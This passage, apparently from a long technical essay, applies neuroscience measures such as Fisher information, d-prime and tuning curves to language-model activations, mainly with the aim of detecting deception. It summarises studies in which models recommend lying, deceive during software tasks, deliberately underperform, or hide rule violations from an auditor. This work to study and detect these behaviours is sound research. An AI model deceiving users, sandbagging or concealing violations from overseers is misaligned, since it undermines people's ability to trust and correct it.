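To apply linear Fisher information or d-prime to a language model, we have to decide what corresponds to the stimulus, the neuron and the noise. Each has a plausible counterpart, but none fits exactly.

| In the brain | Nearest counterpart in a language model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus, such as the direction of a reach | A property of the prompt or situation, such as the incentive to lie | Often a yes-or-no label, with no agreed scale |
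| Neuron | One number in the activation, or one SAE feature | In theory the axes are arbitrary |
| Trial | One prompt, or one sampled answer | Repeating the same text adds almost nothing new |
| Tuning curve | Average activation at each value of the property | Depends on the axes and on the choice of prompts |
| Noise | Variation between prompts or sampled answers, or noise that the researcher adds | The computation itself has almost none |

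Models are much easier to record from than brains. Even the largest recordings from a mouse's V1 miss most of its neurons, whereas researchers have what *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls "perfect access" to the activation of every artificial neuron. They can also run as many prompts as they like, because the model doesn't tire or learn between trials. A bias-corrected estimate of d-prime can need thousands of examples per class, which would be hard to collect from a monkey but take little computing time with a model. Correctly labelled examples of lying, however, are scarce.

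### Where would the noise come from?

Xiao and colleagues write the response of a population of neurons as x = f(s) + n, where n is the variability from trial to trial. They attribute noise correlations to connections between neurons and to shared inputs. A language model has no such n, because every run of the same text through the model (a forward pass) produces the same activations. A chatbot's answers vary because software then draws each token at random from the probabilities the model computed.

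One small exception is that commercial models can give varying answers to the same prompt even when the software always picks the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the company Thinking Machines, explains why. A server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times on a large Qwen model and got 80 different answers. When they kept the order of the additions constant, all 1,000 answers were identical.

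Rounding errors are too small and too avoidable to serve as the noise in a theory of population codes. Without noise, the covariance Σ is zero and has no inverse, and the Fisher information is infinite. Any two prompts that produce different activations are then perfectly distinguishable, even if they differ only by a comma. Researchers therefore need a substitute for noise, and Σ depends on which one they choose.

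**Variation between prompts.** The usual substitute for noise is nuisance variability, with Σ describing how activations differ among prompts with the same label. These prompts vary in length, wording and rhetorical style, which scatters their activations widely. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a study of how signs of harmful intent develop across a model's layers, uses a covariance-corrected direction for this reason. The nearest equivalent in neuroscience would be the seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston, which experimenters treat as seven stimuli and not as seven trials of one.

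This covariance depends on the researcher's choice of prompts. Suppose that lying raises two units by 1 each, and that differences in wording give each unit an independent variance of 1. Then d-prime² is 2, and the AUROC is 0.84. If the researcher also lets the prompts vary in length, and length shifts both units by the same amount, with a variance of 1, then d-prime² falls to 0.67 and the AUROC to 0.72, although the model is the same.

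Length acts here like an information-limiting correlation, because it shifts the units' activations in the same way as a lie does. A neuroscientist couldn't remove such noise, but a researcher studying the model could recover the original value of 2 by using prompts of equal length or subtracting the effect of length. Collecting more prompts wouldn't settle which value is right, because a larger sample gives a better estimate of the covariance only for that mixture of prompts, and another mixture would have a different covariance.

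The label can also be predictable from the design of the prompts. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examines which of two conflicting instructions Llama-3.1-8B follows. A classifier given no activations, only the type of instruction, the two writing styles and the direction of the conflict, predicted the outcome with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, where chance is 0.5. The weakest of three linear probes on the activations reached 0.81, so a probe with that score might be detecting little more than which kind of instruction the prompt contained.

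**Variation between sampled answers.** Researchers can instead keep the prompt fixed and sample many answers. Once the answers diverge, the activations at later tokens differ too. This variation comes from the model's own probabilities, so it is less arbitrary than variation across a set of prompts, though the researcher still chooses the sampling settings, such as temperature.

The covariance now depends on which token's activations we use. It is zero at the last token of the prompt, because the model computes those activations before it writes any of the answer. *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, a blog post by haliseker on models that give in to a user's opinion, found almost identical activations at the prompt whichever answer the model later gave. A nonlinear probe had an AUROC of 0.57 at the prompt and 0.70 at the end of the model's written reasoning. By then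 the activations also reflect the text already written, so a probe may partly be detecting a decision that anyone could find by reading the reasoning.

**Noise added by the researcher.** A third option is to add random numbers to the activations. If the noise is independent and has the same variance σ² in every coordinate, then at that layer

I = |f′|²/σ²

This is the squared length of the slope, in units the researcher chose, and it doesn't measure how the model's own activity varies. But later layers stretch and mix the noise, so the covariance there partly reflects the model's computations.

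Another approach takes the randomness from the model's output. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, treats the draw of the next token as the noise. If p is the model's list of next-token probabilities and a small change v in the activation turns it into q, then

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ vᵀGv

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from p. G is a table of Fisher information computed from the model, with no need for a set of prompts to estimate a covariance. Picozzi checked the formula in 99 combinations of model, layer depth and prompt, covering 11 models. The measured change was between 0.95 and 1.22 times the predicted one, with a median ratio of 1.000.

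This Fisher information measures how well someone could distinguish two activations using only the next token, which is not what a lie detector has to do. If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital with the same probability in a mistake and in a lie, the difference between the two activations has zero length under G at that token, but a probe could still detect it.

### Disturbing honest and deceptive answers

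In a 2026 study, researchers tested how stable deceptive answers are by rephrasing prompts, sampling repeatedly and adding noise. They gave Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 models moral dilemmas in which honesty had a downside. In one, a babysitter has secretly given a chicken sandwich to the child of strict vegetarians and must decide what to tell the parents. The model reasoned in writing and then recommended the honest or the deceptive option. Under all three methods, recommendations to deceive flipped more easily than recommendations to be honest.

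The researchers also took pairs of reasoning texts that ended in the same recommendation and the same option letter, and moved in small steps from the final activation of one to that of the other. A path "survived" if the probability of that letter stayed above one half throughout. They repeated this with random noise, setting its strength as a multiple of the activations' average length.

| Model | Noise | Surviving paths between honest answers | Surviving paths between deceptive answers |
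|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | None | 100% | 49.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 1.0 | 87.4% | 38.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 100% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 99.5% | 83.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.0 | 82.2% | 72.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B | None | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 1.0 | 89.6% | 85.4% |

The researchers conclude that deceptive answers occupy narrower regions of the activation space, which may be separate islands in some models. The evidence is strongest for Olmo and the larger Gemma, but even in those models the gap between honest and deceptive answers was about as large without noise. The gap for Qwen is 172 surviving paths against 164, out of 192 each, which could easily be due to chance. Noise also mattered much less when the models answered without reasoning first. A single dose of noise equal to 2% of the activation's length had no significant effect, except in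 Gemma 3 12B on one of the two sets of dilemmas. The researchers suggest that noise builds up over a long chain of reasoning.

The models advised people in stories to lie, which is different from lying to a user. They were also more likely to recommend deception when it was the last option listed, so the label depended partly on the order of the options, which is unrelated to honesty.

Honest and deceptive answers may have different covariances, which matters for a population analysis. In Olmo, the average cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two activations) was 0.96 for pairs of honest answers and 0.87 for pairs of deceptive ones. The formula for d-prime averages the two within-class covariances, so d-prime doesn't measure the information in a difference in spread. Only a nonlinear readout could use that difference to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

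### Looking for a smooth quantity

In a reaching experiment, the experimenter sets the angle, and a reach at 40° differs from a reach at 30° by a known amount. Deceptiveness has no such scale. People disagree about whether a half-truth, a strategic silence or a line spoken in character counts as deceptive, and in many experiments the label depends on what the model did, so the experimenter doesn't set it. D-prime can be computed from two classes, but tuning curves and their slopes need a quantity that varies smoothly.

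One candidate for the stimulus is the strength of the incentive to lie. In the 2026 dilemmas, the researchers varied how bad the consequences of honesty would be, and the Gemma models were more likely to deceive when the consequences were worse. Some of their other questions control the incentive more tightly. The model has to say whether New York City is in the United States, under a threat that a true answer will cut the power to a hospital for a minute, an hour, a day or a week. Only the phrase giving the duration changes, so any change in the activations is due to that phrase.

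However, different kinds of incentive don't form a single scale. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on software development tasks. The rate of what it calls active deception was 49.9% under neutral instructions, 55.6% with a promised reward and 68.5% under pressure, while the rate of passive deception stayed between 62.6% and 65.2%. *DecepEval* (2026) found nearly the reverse order when nine models used software tools. Incentives raised deception the most in eight of the nine, and pressure raised it the least in all seven models not made by DeepSeek. Individual models also differ. With a promised reward, GLM-5.2's rate of active deception in the software development tasks fell from 62.5% to 49.2%.

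How much is at stake in a situation might work better, since people or models can rate it on a scale. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared such ratings with how deceptive Llama-3.3-70B's answers were. Deception rose with the stakes in two sets of test cases, one about lying and one about deliberately underperforming. It fell in a third set, where the model could hide a possible rule violation from an auditor. This may be because the model was more willing to report a serious violation than a trivial one. The researchers call the relationship "still very unclear".

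These comparisons relate an incentive to the models' behavior. To get a tuning curve, a researcher would average the activations at each level of the incentive over many prompts that differ in other ways. The curve could show that a model represents the incentive, but not necessarily that it represents an intention to deceive. For example, a model could represent a large bribe and still refuse it.

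The choice of scale matters as well. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, give the rule for replacing a quantity s by a rescaled version u:

√I(s) ds = √I(u) du

Fisher information (I) depends on the scale used to measure the stimulus. Suppose we measure the threatened power cut in minutes, then switch to a scale on which each step multiplies the duration by ten. Around one hour, a unit on the new scale is locally equivalent to 138 minutes, so I becomes 138², or about 19,000, times as large, even though the model hasn't changed. Reaches can be measured in degrees, but temptation has no standard unit. The d-prime between two fixed levels doesn't depend on the scale, and neither does the integral of √I over the whole range, which Kriegeskorte and Wei interpret as the length of the path that the average responses trace.

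Another candidate is the model's confidence that a statement is false. *Understanding Large Language Models* recounts that in 2024 Bürger and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from true and false statements. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers predicted truth best. Their labels were binary, but a researcher could replace them with the probability that the model assigns to a statement being false. The researcher could not set this probability directly and would have to find statements at each level. A knowing falsehood also requires the model to assert the statement, which this probability would not measure.

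### Fisher information in networks that learn categories

Even a yes-or-no category can have a smooth quantity underneath it. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, work out what a network should do with such a quantity. Let x be a position on a continuum, such as a series of images that gradually turns a handwritten 4 into a 9. Let y be the category. They define two kinds of Fisher information. F_code(x) is the usual kind, calculated from the units' activity. F_cat(x) measures how fast the category probabilities change with x:

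F_cat(x) = Σ P′(y|x)²/P(y|x)

where the sum runs over the categories. Suppose, for instance, that the log-odds of "9" over "4" rise by 4 for every unit of x. At the boundary, where both are equally likely, F_cat is 4. One unit further on, where the probability of "9" is already 98%, it is only 0.28.

For a wide layer and a continuum with few dimensions, they derive

information in the layer about y = information in x about y − ½ × average of F_cat/F_code

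The last term is the loss caused by noise in the layer. It stays small if F_code is large where F_cat is large, so the network should be most precise near the boundary between categories. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that training with cross-entropy, the standard penalty for wrong predictions, tends to make a network more precise there. People show a similar effect, called categorical perception. They are better at telling apart two stimuli near a category boundary than two equally different stimuli inside one category.

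They tested this on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units that had learned to classify handwritten digits. After training, the Fisher information along a series of 31 images from a 4 to a 9 peaked near the point where the network's answer switched. On another series, from a 1 to a 7, many units had smooth tuning curves that were steepest around the switch, while some units did not respond at all. According to their analysis, the peak can lie slightly off the boundary, towards the more variable category.

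An ordinary trained network has no noise when it runs, so they had to add some. Each unit in the last hidden layer had the response

r = f(x) + σ√f(x) · z

where z is a random number from a standard bell curve. The variance is then proportional to the average response, as it roughly is for the firing of neurons. They set σ to 0.1 for the digits and 0.3 for a simpler example with artificial data. They also made the noise independent between units, which allowed them to add up the units' separate Fisher information. This assumption rules out noise correlations from the start, including the information-limiting kind, and they leave the effect of correlated noise on such networks as an open problem.

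Part of the result may not depend on any particular kind of noise. The cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the activations for neighbouring images was almost perfectly proportional to the Fisher information, and it is much easier to compute in a large network. Researchers could compute the same distance in a language model as they change one phrase of a prompt step by step, and look for a jump where the answer turns from honest to deceptive. The theory gives a reason to expect such a jump if the model learned that distinction during training. But language models mostly learn to predict the next token, so the categories that shape their activations may differ considerably from the labels used in a deception study.

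### Units without natural axes

An electrode records the same neuron whatever coordinates the experimenter uses, but each number in a language model's residual stream depends on the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that layers read from and write to the stream through matrices of weights. We can therefore replace every activation r with Ar, where A is any invertible matrix, and adjust the weights so that the model still computes the same function. The normalisation step in most transformers complicates this slightly. With a simplified version of that step, Elhage and colleagues rotated the coordinates of a real model and found only a negligible effect on its predictions.

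Such a change of coordinates also changes the tuning curves. Suppose one unit has average responses of 0, 1 and 0 to a low, medium and high incentive to lie, and another has 0, 1 and 2. The first looks like a cell tuned to medium incentives. If we use their sum and their difference (second minus first) as the new coordinates, the averages become 0, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 2. Neither new unit prefers a medium incentive, although the two descriptions contain the same information. Kriegeskorte and Wei make the same point about brains, where very different sets of tuning curves can produce the same distances between response patterns.

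In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream aren't quite arbitrary. Some have values up to 20 times larger than those in any other coordinate. In a model with 200 million parameters, Elhage and colleagues found 20 to 60 such coordinates in a typical layer, out of 1,280. They suspect the cause is Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, because it scales each weight's adjustment separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates. A follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, also attributes the large values to Adam. Models trained with randomly rotated coordinates performed as well as ordinary ones, so the large values seem to be a side effect of training. They are a poor reason to treat a coordinate as the model's equivalent of a neuron.

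Fortunately, d-prime doesn't depend on the axes. When r becomes Ar, the difference δ between the class averages becomes Aδ and the covariance Σ becomes AΣAᵀ, so

(Aδ)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aδ) = δᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹Σ⁻¹A⁻¹Aδ = δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

The same two steps work for linear Fisher information, with f′ in place of δ. They also apply to noise that a researcher injects at one layer. If the later layers act on small changes like an invertible matrix A, they transform the signal and the noise in the same way, so the Fisher information doesn't change.

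Other quantities from neuroscience depend on the choice of axes. For the earlier pair of units with slopes of (1, 1) and a noise correlation of 0.5, shuffling raises the information from 1.33 to 2, so a neuroscientist would report a redundancy of 0.67. If we describe the same activity by the sum and the difference of the two units, the noise correlation is zero. Shuffling then changes nothing, so the redundancy is zero, although the information is still 1.33. For neurons, the first description is the natural one because each unit is a physical cell. For a residual stream, a statement such as "these units have correlated noise" means little until we specify the axes.

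The plain length of δ and the cosine similarity between activations also depend on the coordinates, and a few extreme values can dominate both. Picozzi tested whether ten models agreed on which pairs of texts were close together and which were far apart. The average rank correlation was 0.62 when the distances came from middle-layer activations and 0.88 when they came from next-token probabilities, which don't change when the internal coordinates do.

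The invariance of d-prime is exact only for the true δ and Σ. With limited data, researchers often stabilise the estimated covariance by pulling it towards one with equal variances and no correlations, as *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* does. Variances that are equal in one coordinate system may be unequal in another, so the resulting readout depends on the coordinates.

Moving from activations to sparse autoencoder (SAE) features is not an invertible linear change, because the autoencoder zeroes negative strengths. A linear readout of the features can recover less than a linear readout of the original activation, because the autoencoder discards information. It can also recover more, if the zeroing happens to create a mixed feature that separates lies from honest answers.

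## Do language models contain broadly tuned populations?

Language models contain broadly tuned populations for some quantities, including the length of a line of text and calendar years. For these, researchers have found groups of features with smooth, overlapping tuning curves. Other quantities produce erratic curves, and few researchers have looked for tuning to anything related to a model's goals or honesty.

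### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Source code, emails and scanned books often have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line will break, a language model has to track how many characters the line already contains, although its input is tokens with no character counts attached. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and put them back at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

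Gurnee and colleagues then searched a dictionary of 10 million features from a crosscoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder. Ten features had smooth tuning curves that changed a lot with the character count. For example, one was active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. For most character counts, two of the ten are active, and the curves get wider as the count rises. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular part of its surroundings. The widening also resembles the way the brain represents larger numbers more coarsely.

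As in the motor cortex, you can't tell from one unit which side of its peak the value lies on. A single feature can also be inactive for much of the range, so a long-line detector built on the feature that is active from 35 to 55 characters would miss a line of 90.

Gurnee and colleagues would not have found any of this from labels. When they first read the texts that activated the features, they saw dozens of features that seemed vaguely related to line breaks, with no obvious differences between them. They could tell the features apart only after varying the line length in synthetic text, much as a neuroscientist varies the direction of a reach.

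### A curve in six dimensions

Gurnee and colleagues also took the whole activation early in the model and averaged it at each count from 1 to 150. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which points vary most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. In those dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix from some angles. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near each feature.

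A linear probe on the same activations accounts for 98.5% of the variance in the count (R² = 0.985). If all counts from 1 to 150 were equally common, its typical error would be about 5 characters. Despite the probe's accuracy, the model does not store the count along a single direction.

A probe can be accurate and still misdescribe the code. For example, if the activation for a value t is (cos t, sin t, 0.1t), a helix, and t runs through two full turns, a probe that reads only the third coordinate recovers t perfectly. But that coordinate accounts for only 12% of the variance, and changing it alone doesn't turn the activation for one value into the activation for another. Gurnee and colleagues began their project with probes for a single direction and made little progress until they had found the features.

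Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the curve. Erasing the six-dimensional subspace at one early layer greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second experiment, lines were 50 characters wide and the current line had reached 42, so the next word, "aluminum", would not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different count, changing only the six dimensions. This changed whether the model broke the line.

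The timing of learning fits too. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks, and a counting curve emerged abruptly at about the time its predictions became accurate.

### Why a curve is better than a line

One advantage of a curve is resolution. Transformers rescale their activations at each layer, so a model can't simply give high counts much longer vectors. Suppose that no activation may be longer than 1. If 150 counts lie along a straight line from −1 to 1, neighbouring counts are 0.013 apart. Now place them on a closed curve in four dimensions:

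r(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 5t, sin 5t)/√2

Every point on this curve is exactly 1 from the origin, but the curve is 22.7 long, so neighbouring counts are 0.15 apart, which is 11 times the distance. If the noise is independent and has equal variance in every dimension, the linear Fisher information about the count is more than 100 times as high, because it is proportional to the square of the slope.

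Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts even better, but it would take up 150 dimensions that the model needs for other things. It would also make 42 as different from 43 as from 140, so a small counting error would do as much damage as a large one.

A drawback of the curve is that it passes fairly close to itself. In the four-dimensional example, the cosine similarity between two points falls to −0.1 when t differs by 36° and climbs back to 0.65 at 72°. Gurnee and colleagues found the same kind of rebound, which they call ringing, in Claude. It also appeared when they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its neighbours and repelling all others, so it seems to follow from packing many values into few dimensions.

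A curve also makes comparison easy. To sense that a line is nearly full, the model has to compare the current count i with the line's width k. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, compare vectors by multiplying them. If each quantity were a single number, their product would simply rise with both and would have no peak at any particular gap. If both lie on a circle, with i and k as angles, a head can rotate one of them by a fixed offset g, and the product becomes

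cos(k − i − g)

This is highest when the remaining space, k − i, equals g. Several heads in Claude do something similar with its counting curve. One responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but other heads have different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the distances well. The heads are themselves a small population with broad, overlapping tuning curves.

When a representation is curved, no single set of detector weights is best at every value. The slope f′ changes direction along the curve, and so do the best weights, Σ⁻¹f′. One probe can give a fair estimate across the whole range, but the best readout for distinguishing 42 from 43 will differ from the best one for distinguishing 120 from 121. If a model represented its confidence that a statement is false along a curve, a probe trained on blatant lies might do poorly on statements the model is only fairly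 sure are false.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

The counting features came from one model and one task. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied nine quantities in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperature, age, colour, day of the week, year and the political slant of a text. They trained five designs of sparse autoencoder on the model's activations and distinguished three ways features can represent a manifold, their term for a curve or curved surface on which activations lie.

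| | Number of features | Features active at one value | Example for a circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | As few as the dimensions that contain the curve | The same group throughout, at varying strengths | Two features, one for each axis |
| Shattering | Many | One or very few, different for each stretch | Twelve features, one for each hour on a clock |
| Dilution | Many | Several redundant ones, in overlapping groups | Dozens of features, with several active at each hour |

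Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling, because each feature responds to only part of the range.

In tests on artificial data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that an autoencoder's ability to capture a shape depends on how many features it can use at once. It shattered the shapes when it could use too few and diluted them when it could use too many. The autoencoders for Llama also diluted shapes. As the researchers added features, the reconstruction of each curve kept improving well past the number of dimensions needed to contain it.

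In the tuning curves for years, some features rise and fall smoothly over several decades, while others peak every ten years, at the same final digit. A feature that fires for 1947, 1957 and 1967 can't identify the year on its own, but combined with a feature for the 1950s, it can identify 1957. Part of the final-digit tuning may reflect how the text is tokenized, since Llama 3.1 splits "1957" into the tokens "195" and "7".

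Different autoencoders learned quite different features for the same curve, but each autoencoder's features together gave very similar coordinates along it. This favours reading the features as a group, because a detector built on one feature may depend on which autoencoder the researcher trained.

### Finding the groups without labels

Pooling features into one readout requires knowing which features belong together. Grouping them by similar direction can fail, because features that capture a circle can be perpendicular, and features that cover neighbouring stretches need not point in similar directions either.

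Bhalla and colleagues instead grouped features by how they fire together. They used the Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets and which neuroscientists have applied to recordings of many cells. It considers only whether feature i is on (sᵢ = 1) or off (sᵢ = −1), and gives each pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the first sum runs over features and the second over pairs. The value hᵢ reflects how often feature i is on. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be on together once we account for all the others, negative if they exclude each other, and zero if they have no direct relation. For units with Gaussian responses, the entries of the inverse covariance Σ⁻¹ play the same role.

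For just two features,

J = ¼ ln[p(both on) × p(both off) / (p(only first on) × p(only second on))]

Suppose two features are each on in 10% of texts. If they are independent, both are on in 1% of texts and J is 0. If both are on in 5%, J is 0.71 and the ordinary correlation between their on-off states is 0.44. If both are on in only 0.1%, J is −0.63, but the ordinary correlation is just −0.10. Correlation stays near zero even when the features exclude each other, because two rare features would seldom coincide anyway. This matters for tiling, where exclusion is the main sign that features belong to the same curve.

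These couplings come from texts in which the represented quantity varies, so they are not noise correlations. For example, features for two separate decades exclude each other because no year belongs to both.

The method then groups features that have strong couplings, whether positive or negative. Bhalla and colleagues compared it with four alternatives on colours, days and temperature. Couplings separated the three quantities clearly, as did the chance that one feature is on given that another is. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test used only three features for each quantity.

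The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias when applied to a whole autoencoder without labels. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which tracks epistemic uncertainty in the form of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing.

Political bias and uncertainty are the closest of these to value-relevant features. A model's political leaning could affect what it pursues, and a model that sounds certain while representing doubt misleads its reader. But both groups of features describe the text the model is processing. A partisan article could activate the political features in a model whose own answers are neutral, and the uncertainty features could respond to a physics paper's doubt about a measurement when the model has no doubt about its own claims. None of the nine quantities was deception. Bhalla and colleagues also call this kind of grouping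 a workaround, because features with mixed selectivity blur the boundaries between groups.

### Where smooth tuning is missing

Some ordered quantities produce less tidy curves. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested several ordered quantities in two Gemma models and a Qwen model. They had sparse autoencoders only for the Gemma models. In those, they examined the 20 features whose average activation varied most with each quantity, and counted a feature as selective if its peak was more than three times its mean. The table gives the range across models at the best layer.

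| Quantity | Linear probe on new examples | Selective features out of 20 | Tuning curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of nested brackets | 53–57% correct | 9–15 | Some peak at particular depths |
| Indentation of Python code | 94–95% correct | 7–8 | Mostly favour no indentation |
| Row of a table | 75–82% correct | 8–10 | Mostly favour the first row |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | R² of 0.54–0.69 | 10–12 | Erratic |

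Bassi and Tomar's evidence for clean tiling of bracket depth is weaker than it looks. In the smaller Gemma model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 are almost identical, and only depth 0 is clearly different. The probe also scored at least 99% on its training examples and far lower on new ones. Much of the signal may therefore reflect only whether any bracket is open.

They suggest that curves are clean when the current token reveals the quantity, and messier when the model has to combine information from several positions. Claude's character count is a counterexample, since its curves are clean even though it depends on every token in the line. Gurnee and colleagues instead attribute their clean result to the model doing the task very well.

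Models can contain units tuned to numbers despite the erratic curves for number size. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined single neurons in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Every model had neurons that closely tracked a number's size on new examples. These neurons are in the layers that process each token separately. Unlike coordinates of the residual stream, they have natural axes, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each neuron individually.

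The shape of the tuning curves depended on how Wu and colleagues selected the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, they found only neurons whose activity steadily rose or fell. Bell-shaped curves score badly on this measure. For instance, responses of 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 to the numbers 1 to 5 have zero correlation with the number. When they fitted a quadratic curve instead, they found hundreds to thousands of neurons with bell-shaped curves in every model. These were common among the best-tuned neurons in Llama, Phi and Mistral models but rare among those in Qwen.

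In the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the bell-shaped neurons had fairly similar tuning curves for numerals and number words, such as "17" and "seventeen". The two curves had an average correlation of 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons, so the bell-shaped neurons respond partly to magnitude and not just to particular digits. A search for deception units that ranks them by correlation with a severity score would miss bell-shaped ones, such as a unit that responds most to half-truths.

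Selection can also make single units look better than they are. In one representative model, the neurons most selective for particular concepts had a d-prime of about 6 on the examples Wu and colleagues used to choose them, but about 2 on new examples. If the scores follow bell curves, these values correspond to an almost perfect AUROC and an AUROC of 0.92.

### Do neurons become more selective in larger models?

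In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) found that only a shrinking share of neurons becomes more specialised as models grow. If neurons in general did so, pooling might eventually become unnecessary. They ran the same text through pairs of independently trained models, ranging from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and looked for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of neurons, one from each model, that were each other's closest match.

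The number of Rosetta neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has four times as many Rosetta neurons, so their share falls by 60%. Rosetta neurons became more selective in larger models, while the average selectivity of the other neurons stayed close to zero. However, selectivity was measured by how far a neuron's output favours a few particular words, which is only an indirect measure of how broadly the neuron is tuned to its input.

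A single Rosetta neuron can be an excellent detector. Dravid and colleagues used one to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. Its F1 score was 0.98, where 1 would mean selecting all the JavaScript and nothing else. Another neuron that responded to JavaScript but had no match in the other model scored 0.09.

They explain the pattern as competition for a limited number of neurons. A feature gets a neuron mostly to itself if representing it cleanly improves the model's predictions enough, and the other features share neurons. JavaScript is common in training data and easy to recognise. Deception takes many forms and is often invisible in the text, so it may be unlikely to get its own neuron, though the study didn't test this.

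### Tuning to emotion, harm and being tested

Research on emotion provides the closest thing to a tuning curve for a value-relevant quantity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories for each of 171 emotions, about characters who feel that emotion. To get a direction for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in neutral text, to reduce variation unrelated to emotion.

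They then gave the model messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and the number of milligrams ranges from safe to dangerous. Activity along the emotion directions, measured just before the model's reply, changed with the dose. Since the wording stayed almost constant, the directions must track something about what the dose means for the user.

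This experiment is closer to a reaching task than most language model research is. But each curve describes a readout that pools the whole activation, so it doesn't show whether different units respond to mild, moderate and severe danger. Calculating Fisher information would also require knowing the spread of activations at each dose.

Sofroniew and colleagues also measured a model's preferences on a scale, and preferences are much closer to goals than line lengths are. They had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people, and used its choices to score each activity. Activation along the "blissful" direction correlated with this score at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" direction at −0.74. These are among the strongest of 171 correlations, so they may be somewhat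 inflated.

Other researchers have mapped how emotion directions relate to each other. Psychologists often describe emotions by their valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are), and arrange them roughly in a circle. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports such a circle in language models. The direction along which the emotions varied most had a correlation of up to 0.89 with human ratings of valence. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found a similar layout in a Gemma model without chatbot training, and *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that valence and arousal also organise a space built from SAE features. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes a V shape with neutral emotions at the point.

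If emotion directions lie in a circle, each has cosine tuning. A text whose activation lies at angle φ in the circle's plane produces a response proportional to cos(φ − θ) along an emotion direction at angle θ, which is the rule Georgopoulos and colleagues found in the motor cortex. But researchers construct the emotion directions, whereas motor cortex cells exist whether or not anyone records them. A circle fits in two dimensions, so two features could produce this layout just as well as a large population could.

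Valence is also more dependable than arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) tested two open models on stories written by each of them. In both models, the correlation with arousal was more than twice as high when Gemma wrote the stories.

Researchers studying harm have mostly compared two classes instead of grading severity. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) contrasts harmful requests with benign ones in 12 models and finds the signal concentrated along one direction at the layers it tested. By contrast, *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) infers that the self-harm signal in Gemma is spread across the activation space, because a linear probe separated posts about self-harm from other posts well but the difference-of-means direction did not. This result doesn't show that many separate units carry the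 signal. A linear probe also reads a single direction, and correlated nuisance variability can make the difference-of-means direction a poor readout even when another direction works well.

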